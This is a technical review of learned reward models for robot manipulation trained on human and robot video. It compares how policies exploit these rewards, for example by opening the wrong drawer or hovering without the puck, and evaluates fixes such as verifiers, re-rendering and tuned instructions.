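The table compares these experiments with several from earlier sections. "People" means the reward was trained only on human footage, not counting any general image training. Percentages are success rates unless noted otherwise.

| Study | Footage behind the reward | Reward | Optimizer | Independent measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sermanet and colleagues | People, some robot arms | Matching a human video frame by frame | Reinforcement learning, real arm | Weight of beads poured | Poured most of the beads |
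| Zakka and colleagues, pushing | People | Closeness to average final image | Reinforcement learning, simulated arm | Puck position | Learned to push the puck |
| Alakuijala and colleagues, pushing | People | HOLD alone | Reinforcement learning, simulated arm | Puck position | Matched the arm's position, ignored the puck |
| Escontrela and colleagues, arm tasks | Simulated arms | Video likelihood | Reinforcement learning, simulated arms | Simulator's task reward | Rarely moved until the researchers skipped frames |
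| Ma and colleagues, kitchen | People | VIP | Trajectory search, simulated arm | Simulator's success test | 30% to 44% with more search |
| Ma and colleagues, real tasks | People | VIP | Weighted copying of recordings | A person's judgement | 60% to 100%, depending on the task |
| Verghese and Atkeson | People | VIP | Reinforcement learning, real arm | Success in 20 attempts per run | Fell on all three tasks |
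| Verghese and Atkeson | People | Object motion | Reinforcement learning, real arm | Success in 20 attempts per run | Rose on all three tasks |
| Luo and colleagues, drawer | Mostly robots, some people | Robometer | Reinforcement learning, simulated arm | Drawer positions | Success and wrong-object failures both rose |
| Luo and colleagues, blue decoy | Included people in kitchens | LIV | Choice among 24 noise patterns, simulated arm | Cube positions | Fell from 32% to 6% |
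| *Robometer*, bowl | Mostly robots, some people | Robometer | Reinforcement learning, real arm | Success in 20 trials | Rose from 20% to 85% |

Human video was used in some experiments that went well and some that went badly. VIP improved results for one robot that learned by copying recordings, but worsened them for another that learned by trial and error.

### What the choice of footage and tasks leaves open

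The drawer percentages don't apply to rewards such as VIP or HOLD, which use a goal image. Robometer and RoboReward take an instruction as input, and the failure Luo and colleagues measured was in connecting the word "middle" with the right drawer. A goal image shows which drawer should be open, so a reward based on one doesn't have to make that connection. It may still give too much weight to the arm's position, but these experiments can't show how often that would lead the arm to the wrong drawer.

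These results also can't show whether human footage makes a reward easier to exploit. RoboReward was trained on robot recordings and Robometer mostly on them, so the embodiment gap can't explain their mistakes. LIV was trained partly on human footage, but it also takes an instruction and only one image as input, and either could explain its failure. A proper test would train the same kind of reward once on human video and once on robot video, then run the same optimizer on both without a success signal. None of the studies in the table did this. Dashora and colleagues varied the footage for ViVa, but they kept a true success reward throughout.

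The choice of tasks can bias the results in either direction. Verghese and Atkeson chose their two simulated tasks because the human video collections contained many examples of them, which probably favours a reward learned from those collections. Ma and colleagues used all 12 tasks that their simulated kitchen supported, which better guards against selecting only tasks where the reward works well.

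Luo and colleagues had the opposite aim, and their tasks suit it. Both scenes contain a tempting wrong object, and the upper drawer was already partly open. For the first drawer policy, they tried 12 layouts with eight attempts each and chose the most successful layout among those with two to six successes. They applied this fixed rule before training on any reward, so it doesn't undermine the comparison with the ground truth. But the 10.9-point increase was measured in a scene with a good opportunity for exploitation. That particular failure couldn't occur in a scene with only one drawer.

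## Making the reward harder to exploit

In many of the failures described so far, a reward based on goal images gave too much weight to the arm, or a reward based on instructions accepted the right action on the wrong object. A true success signal helped HOLD, and an exploration bonus kept VIPER's agents from standing still, but neither changes what the learned reward measures. Other repairs change the learned reward itself, and the simplest of these start with the images it receives.

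### Taking the hand out of the picture

A human hand looks very different from a gripper, and the hand's position predicts elapsed time so well that a network may ignore everything else. Chang, Prakash and Gupta (2023), in *Look Ma, No Hands! Agent-Environment Factorization of Egocentric Videos*, separate the hand from the rest of each image. One network finds the hand, and a diffusion model replaces it with what was probably behind it. The diffusion model also uses three earlier frames, which often show the part of the scene that the hand now hides. A green dot then marks the hand's highest point. A gripper in the same place gets the same dot, so the two inputs look much more alike.

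Chang and colleagues trained a reward on first-person clips of people opening drawers, cupboards and fridges. The network predicted from a single image how much of the clip had passed. They tested it on 25 recordings of a hand-held grabbing tool doing the same tasks. The Spearman correlation between the scores and the true frame order was 0.558 with the original images, 0.605 with the hand painted out and 0.614 with the dot added. Most of the improvement came from removing the hand. The recordings were demonstrations, so the test didn't measure how the reward scores failed attempts.

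A real robot then learned to open a drawer, and it did better with the painted images and the dot than with either alternative. But it chose only one number per attempt, how far to reach before grasping and pulling back. With so few behaviours to choose from, the optimizer had little chance of finding an exploit.

The reward needs the dot to guide the arm towards the handle before anything moves, but the dot also lets the network once again predict elapsed time from the position of the hand, as HOLD did. The painting is also partly a guess, so if the arm hides the puck from the camera, the model may paint the puck where it used to be. Each image takes 13.6 seconds, which Chang and colleagues consider too slow for real-time use on a robot.

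### Scoring the relations between objects

*Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos* (Kumar, Zamora and colleagues, 2022) introduces GraphIRL, which replaces the pixels with boxes that a detector draws around the hand and the objects. It describes each box by its corner coordinates and the distances from its centre to the centres of the others, so the network receives no colours, textures or backgrounds. The network processes every box and every pair of boxes, then averages the results into an embedding. Training uses XIRL's cycle-consistency loss, and the reward is again the closeness to the average final embedding.

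The footage showed real people reaching for a target, pushing an object and putting a peg in a box, with objects and backgrounds unlike the robot's. Kumar and colleagues trained simulated arms on the learned reward alone. On the pushing task, the arm succeeded in 83 percent of attempts with the learned reward, 51 percent with a hand-written reward and 19 percent with XIRL. They then ran the policies on a physical arm, 15 times per task.

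| Reward used in simulation | Push | Reach | Peg in box |
|---|---|---|---|
| XIRL | 27% | 26% | 6% |
| Hand-written | 47% | 93% | 60% |
| GraphIRL | 60% | 86% | 53% |

They also reran the puck-pushing task from XIRL's evaluation, but moved the goal between attempts and removed the success reward. XIRL succeeded in 12.5 percent of attempts, compared with 45.5 percent for GraphIRL. XIRL's earlier result therefore depended partly on the success reward, the fixed goal, or both.

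GraphIRL had a large advantage in these comparisons because, during reinforcement learning, its boxes came from the simulator's record of object positions, while XIRL had to interpret unfamiliar images. The optimizer also couldn't exploit detector errors, for example by hiding an object behind the arm, because there was no detector. The result shows that positions in human videos contain enough information to learn the goal of pushing, but not that the reward would resist exploitation when a detector has to find the objects. The object-motion reward of Verghese and Atkeson is better evidence on that point, because it improved a real robot that practised with camera images.

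Boxes also omit details such as whether a cup is full or a cloth is neatly folded. Two cubes of the same size in the same place have the same description whatever their colour, so a decoy cube would produce the same reward as the real one unless the detector told them apart.

### Making failures out of successes

Better inputs don't train a network to recognize failure. Lee and colleagues trained RoboReward only on footage of real robots, most of it successful demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment, a dataset pooled from many laboratories. They added attempts from RoboArena, where people choose tasks for robot policies and grade the results.

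To make up for the shortage of failures, they altered the demonstrations in the same two ways as for their benchmark, by changing the instruction (relabelling) or cutting the video short (clipping). For relabelling, a vision-language model describes what the robot did, a language model proposes instructions that this behaviour would satisfy only partly or not at all, and a final check discards doubtful examples. Relabelling should train the model to base its score on the instruction as well as the video, and clipping should stop it from giving a full score to an attempt that starts well but is unfinished.

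The process is too slow to run during reinforcement learning, but it only has to run once. It produced about 45,000 training examples. Lee and colleagues then trained the smaller, 4B model without some of these examples and measured its average error in grades.

| Training data | Whole benchmark | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without clipped videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without any artificial failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

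Adding artificial failures to the training data greatly reduced the error on the whole benchmark but made no difference on RoboArena, where the failures are natural. Much of the rest of the benchmark contains failures made by the same artificial process, so the model was partly tested on the kind of example it was trained on. However, RoboArena uses only one type of robot, and training on its natural failures alone clearly did not prepare the model well enough for other types.

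Training on the finished 8B model's grades raised a real robot arm's success rate from 5 to 50 percent at moving a toy monkey and from 10 to 80 percent at opening a drawer. With a person giving the rewards, the arm reached 75 and 90 percent. But in the simulated cabinet, the model gave wrong-drawer failures the same average score as successes, so relabelling had not taught it to distinguish one drawer from another there.

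### Comparing attempts instead of grading them

Robometer's training uses comparisons between attempts, so nobody has to score how much of the task a failed attempt completed. Someone who watches a robot lift a cup and then drop it would struggle to say whether it had done 10 percent of the task or 40, but could easily say that a robot that put the cup away did better.

The network receives an instruction and two videos and predicts which video fits the instruction better. If it gives probability $p$ to the correct video, the loss is $-\ln p$. It also predicts progress at each frame of the first video and whether the task is complete. Because the same network makes all these predictions, learning to compare videos can also improve its progress scores.

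Some pairs contrast an expert's success with a failed attempt at the same task. Others combine videos of two different tasks with the instruction for only one of them, and the mismatched video has a target progress of zero throughout. The remaining pairs contrast a normal video with a copy in which part of the action runs backwards, so the robot appears to undo its work. Every video is reduced to eight frames so that the model can't use length to tell which is better. The footage includes real robots, simulated robots and people, and many of the robot attempts are failures.

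*Robometer* reports how well different versions of the model ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts in new scenes. The measure is a Kendall coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one.

| Training | Ranking of attempts | Correlation with frame order |
|---|---|---|
| Progress on successes only | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| With comparisons added | 0.54 | 0.95 |
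| With failed attempts added too | 0.64 | 0.94 |

The ranking improved a great deal but the correlation with frame order hardly changed, so an engineer who checked only frame order would have had almost no reason to prefer the last version. In a smaller experiment on two unseen simulated tasks, policies also learned fastest with the version trained on comparisons and failures.

The paper acknowledges that the model may still miss rare or subtle failures unlike those in its training data. The model also can't detect a weak grip until the object visibly slips.

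### The case for collecting more failures

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position* that laboratories should collect and publish far more recordings of robots failing, performing clumsily or behaving dangerously. They compared three reward models with people's ratings of attempts in RoboArena. The models' rankings of pairs of attempts matched people's 72 to 77 percent of the time when the task was picking up and placing objects, but only 52 to 62 percent of the time when it was using tools, where guessing would achieve 50 percent. In a separate example, all three models gave high scores to a robot that lifted a lid but knocked it into a bowl it had been told to avoid.

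They then put examples of failures into the prompt of one of the models. Written descriptions made little difference. Adding videos of the failures improved accuracy by about 8 percent on simple tasks, and adding a score for each moment of a failed attempt improved it by about 10 percent even on pouring and tool use.

This agrees with the results for Robometer, but the experiment was narrow. Its examples came from the same tasks as the test, so it can't show that failures at one task help a model judge another. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy also didn't train any policies on the improved scores. They added up each model's scores over the whole attempt, and as with the hovering robot, a high total may only mean that an attempt reached a fairly good state early and stayed there. Some of the disagreement with people may come from adding up the scores rather than from the model.

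Adding more failed attempts to the training videos can even do harm if the training method treats them as successes, as happened when Mattson and colleagues mixed failures into XIRL's videos. Robometer avoids this by training its network on comparisons that show which attempt was better.

The main drawback of collecting failures is the robot and human time it takes. Someone has to run the robot, reset the scene and rate the result, and some failures break things. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy also consider having reward models estimate their own uncertainty instead, but they argue that a model's false positive rate is very hard to calibrate without failures to test it on. Their most practical request is that laboratories stop discarding the failures they already record. This seems right, since keeping them takes little effort and even imperfectly labelled failures can be used in comparisons.

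Training on failed attempts would help less with rewards learned only from human video. People seldom film themselves failing, and a hand fumbling a cup doesn't look much like a robot gripper missing it.

### Whether an instruction settles the goal

A video of someone opening the middle drawer is consistent with the goal of opening any drawer. The words "open the middle drawer" should remove the ambiguity, but only if the network connects "middle" with the correct drawer. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one.

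This weakness is surprising in a model whose training included mismatched instructions. A likely explanation is that the mismatched pairs came from an enormous range of tasks. A network can reject most of them based on obvious differences, such as the robot picking up a cup instead of opening a drawer, so it rarely has to distinguish between two drawers in the same cabinet.

Luo and colleagues recommend training on failures in which the robot performs the requested action on a different object in the scene. Relabelling could produce these failures easily, because any video of an upper drawer opening is a failure at "open the middle drawer". But the vision-language model that describes the video would have to identify which drawer opened, and it may also confuse one drawer with another.

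Luo and colleagues also tried scoring each attempt twice, once with the correct instruction and once with an instruction naming the wrong drawer, and subtracting the second score from the first. If a model scored both correctly, successes would have a large positive difference. With Robometer, the difference ranked wrong-object failures above successes. Successes scored higher on average with the wrong instruction than with the correct one, so subtracting turned a good average score into a negative one.

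### Tuning the instruction on a few demonstrations

An instruction can also fail if it doesn't make clear when the task is finished. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026), a simulated arm had to assemble a nut, and its only reward came from a general vision-language model that judged whether it had succeeded. The reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task. The model often reported success as soon as the arm picked up the nut, so the arm could earn the reward without assembling it.

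Demo2Reward leaves the vision-language model unchanged and searches for a better instruction for it before training the policy. The search starts with successful robot demonstrations, three per task in simulation and ten on a real robot. It cuts each demonstration at every time step, which gives many clips that end before the task is done and some that end in success. A second vision-language model reads the current instruction and some of the mistakes it caused, then proposes a new one. If the new instruction does better on the clips, it replaces the old one. The search runs for 100 rounds.

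Let TNR be the share of unfinished clips that the model correctly rejects and TPR the share of finished clips that it correctly accepts. The search maximizes

$$\mathrm{TNR}+0.01\,\mathrm{TPR}.$$

On a can-moving task, the model accepted every finished clip with the original instruction but also accepted 26.1 percent of the unfinished ones, for a score of 0.739 + 0.010 = 0.749. With the best instruction found, it accepted 68.8 percent of the finished clips and none of the unfinished ones, for a score of 1.007.

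Rewarding only 69 percent of successes is a sensible trade if failures never earn a reward, because the robot still has to succeed to earn anything and only learns more slowly. If lifting the can earns a reward, the robot may never learn to put it down. The danger is that an instruction that makes the model reject everything scores 1.000, barely less than the best one. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore repeated the search from several starting points and kept the best result.

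In simulation, policies trained with the tuned instructions had success rates up to 40 percent higher than policies trained with the originals. On one task, pushing a mug under a coffee machine, they nearly matched policies trained on true success. A real robot arm trained with a tuned instruction learned to put a lid on a pot about as well as it did with a hand-written success test. After about 100 attempts, its success rate was 20 percent higher than with the original instruction.

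The false positive rate of zero calls for some caution because Gumbsch and colleagues measured it on the same demonstrations that guided the search. The only failures in those clips are successful attempts that aren't finished yet, so they never show a dropped can or the wrong can. The search can also produce strange wording, such as an instruction that called a blue stick red, apparently because that matched how the model perceived the image. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that the instructions may stop working if the visual conditions change.

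### Why staying close to the initial policy is not enough

If the reward can't be fixed, an engineer might try to limit the damage by keeping the policy close to its starting point. The usual method is the Kullback–Leibler penalty with weight $\beta$, and the reweighting rule for weak optimization shows why it is disappointing. Let $S$ stand for successes and $W$ for wrong-object failures. If $\Delta p$ is the change in an outcome's share, $p_0$ its initial share, $\bar r_c$ its mean reward and $\bar r$ the overall mean, then

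$$\frac{\Delta p(W)}{\Delta p(S)}\approx\frac{p_0(W)\,(\bar r_W-\bar r)}{p_0(S)\,(\bar r_S-\bar r)} .$$

The weight $\beta$ has cancelled. A tighter limit shrinks both changes but leaves their ratio the same.

In the drawer example with constant scores, setting $1/\beta$ to 1 raises success by 6.0 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 4.3. Setting it to 0.5 raises them by 2.9 and 2.1 points. Either way, each point of success comes with about 0.7 points of wrong-object failure. An infinitely strong penalty would eliminate the exploit, but it would also prevent the policy from learning anything.

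The experiments fit this account. When Luo and colleagues trained policies on Robometer, wrong-object failures grew with the distance from the initial policy at every checkpoint they measured. Limiting that distance can still prevent the worse outcome seen in the setup with 24 noise patterns, where strong optimization pushed the arm so far towards the highest-scoring attempts that success collapsed.

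### Updating the reward as the policy learns

A frozen reward keeps its mistakes throughout training. If the scoring model also trains on the policy's latest attempts, an exploit can become a training example soon after the robot discovers it. Christiano and colleagues did this by having people judge new clips while the agent learned. When they collected all the judgements at the start, the agent sometimes learned odd behaviour. In the game Pong, it learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies.

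VICE, which Fu, Singh and colleagues introduced in *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018), works without continuing human judgements. It trains a classifier on examples of successful outcomes and uses the policy's own experience as the negative examples. In a simplified version with equal numbers of each, the best possible classifier gives state $s$ the score

$$D(s)=\frac{g(s)}{g(s)+q(s)},$$

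where $g(s)$ is how common the state is among the examples of success and $q(s)$ is how common it is in the robot's attempts. If the robot hovers over the mark without the puck, $g$ is zero, so the score falls to zero once the classifier has caught up.

However, the robot's successes also count as negative examples. Suppose half the success images show the puck near the left edge of the mark and half near the right, and the robot always leaves it on the left. The left position now scores 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one third, while the right position scores 1. The reward pushes the robot away from correct behaviour, and after the robot switches to the right, the reward pushes it back to the left. Each reversal makes the optimizer's estimates of which actions are worthwhile out of date.

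Human footage makes this worse. If the success images show hands and the robot's attempts show grippers, the classifier can separate them perfectly without using any information about the puck, and every robot attempt scores zero. Painting out both hand and gripper could help, but any leftover difference would be enough for the classifier to tell the two sets of images apart.

PROGRESSOR, by Ayalew and colleagues, makes a gentler correction by lowering the predicted progress for the robot's attempts while continuing to train on expert videos. Suppose each update moves the score for the robot's images to 90 percent of its current value, while the expert videos pull the score for a finished task towards 1. Hovering appears only in the robot's attempts, so its score drops from 0.9 to 0.43 after seven updates. Finished tasks appear in both, and if the robot and the expert contribute equal numbers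 of them, their score settles where $x=(1+0.9x)/2$, which is 0.91. If the robot's successes outnumber the expert's by nine to one, it settles at only 0.53. The reward for success can therefore shrink as the robot gets better at the task.

There is little evidence for this approach with human video. PROGRESSOR's trial-and-error experiments used no human video. VIPER's frozen model outperformed an adversarial reward that also learned from the agent's attempts, although the two methods differ in other ways too.

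### A verifier trained on labelled outcomes

Luo and colleagues used the policy's own failures to train a reward that stayed fixed during each training run. They collected 384 simulated attempts at a drawer task, three quarters of them from policies at earlier stages of development, and used the simulator's state to label each as a success or a failure. They trained a small classifier, called a verifier, to predict these labels from features of the policy's camera images. Its estimate of the probability of success became the reward.

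The verifier gave the second initial policy's wrong-object failures an average score of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for all attempts, so the reweighting rule predicts that these failures will become less common. The table shows the changes after training, in percentage points, and those for the re-rendered reward, a correction that needs no labels.

| Initial policy | Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
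|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Robometer | +8.4 | +3.8 |
| Second | Verifier | +15.8 | −1.2 |
| Second | Robometer × verifier | +15.5 | −0.6 |
| Second | Ground truth, at each step | +13.3 | −1.6 |
| First | Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| First | Re-rendered Robometer | +14.1 | +1.9 |
| First | Ground truth, at the end | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The verifier worked about as well as the ground truth. Multiplying its score by Robometer's didn't help, so on this task a few hundred labels were more useful than a model trained on a million recordings. In the setup with 24 noise patterns, two comparable runs with the verifier reached 55 and 53 successes out of 64, while the corresponding runs with Robometer alone reached 4 each.

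However, every task needs its own verifier. For stacking, Luo and colleagues used one version with 456 labels and another with 2,536. On a real robot, a person would have to supply these labels. Both counts are well below the 5,040 attempts in a single full training run, but needing labels for each new task removes the main advantage of a general reward model. A frozen verifier can also have its own false positives that none of the labelled attempts revealed.

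### Putting the other objects back

The second correction keeps Robometer and changes the images it scores. After each attempt, the program copies the simulator's state, returns every object not named in the instruction to its initial position, and renders the images again. If the robot opened the upper drawer instead of the middle one, the new images show both drawers closed, as if the attempt had achieved nothing.

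On the first policy's attempts, this lowered the average score for wrong-object failures to 0.19 and left the average for successes almost unchanged at 0.61. Training then gave almost the same results as training on the ground-truth reward. On the stacking task, in the arrangement where Robometer had made decoy stacks more common, training on the re-rendered reward eliminated the decoy stacks and raised success from 19 to 82 percent.

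The benefit also carried over to the physical drawers. Policies trained in simulation on the re-rendered reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 percent of 120 trials, compared with 24.2 percent for the original Robometer policies, and succeeded about as often. The new policies were tested after the others, so a change in conditions could have affected the comparison. However, each of the three new policies opened the wrong drawer fewer times than any of the three original ones.

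To check whether rendering the images a second time was enough to help, Luo and colleagues rendered the final state again without putting anything back. Wrong-object failures still increased on both tasks, so putting objects back was responsible for the improvement. They also tried a simpler rule that gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved, but it failed on the drawer task because successful attempts often nudge the other drawers.

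The method needs no outcome labels, but it does require knowing which objects the instruction names, which is the information Robometer failed to extract from the word "middle". It would also go wrong on a task that requires moving something the instruction doesn't mention, such as lifting a lid to get at the soup. Because it leaves the arm and the named object unchanged, a robot that earns a high score by hovering over an untouched puck would still earn that score.

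The biggest restriction is that the method needs a simulator. In a real kitchen, a program can't put a drawer back and photograph the scene again. It would have to edit the camera images, much as Chang and colleagues paint out a hand, and the optimizer could exploit any mistakes in the editing.
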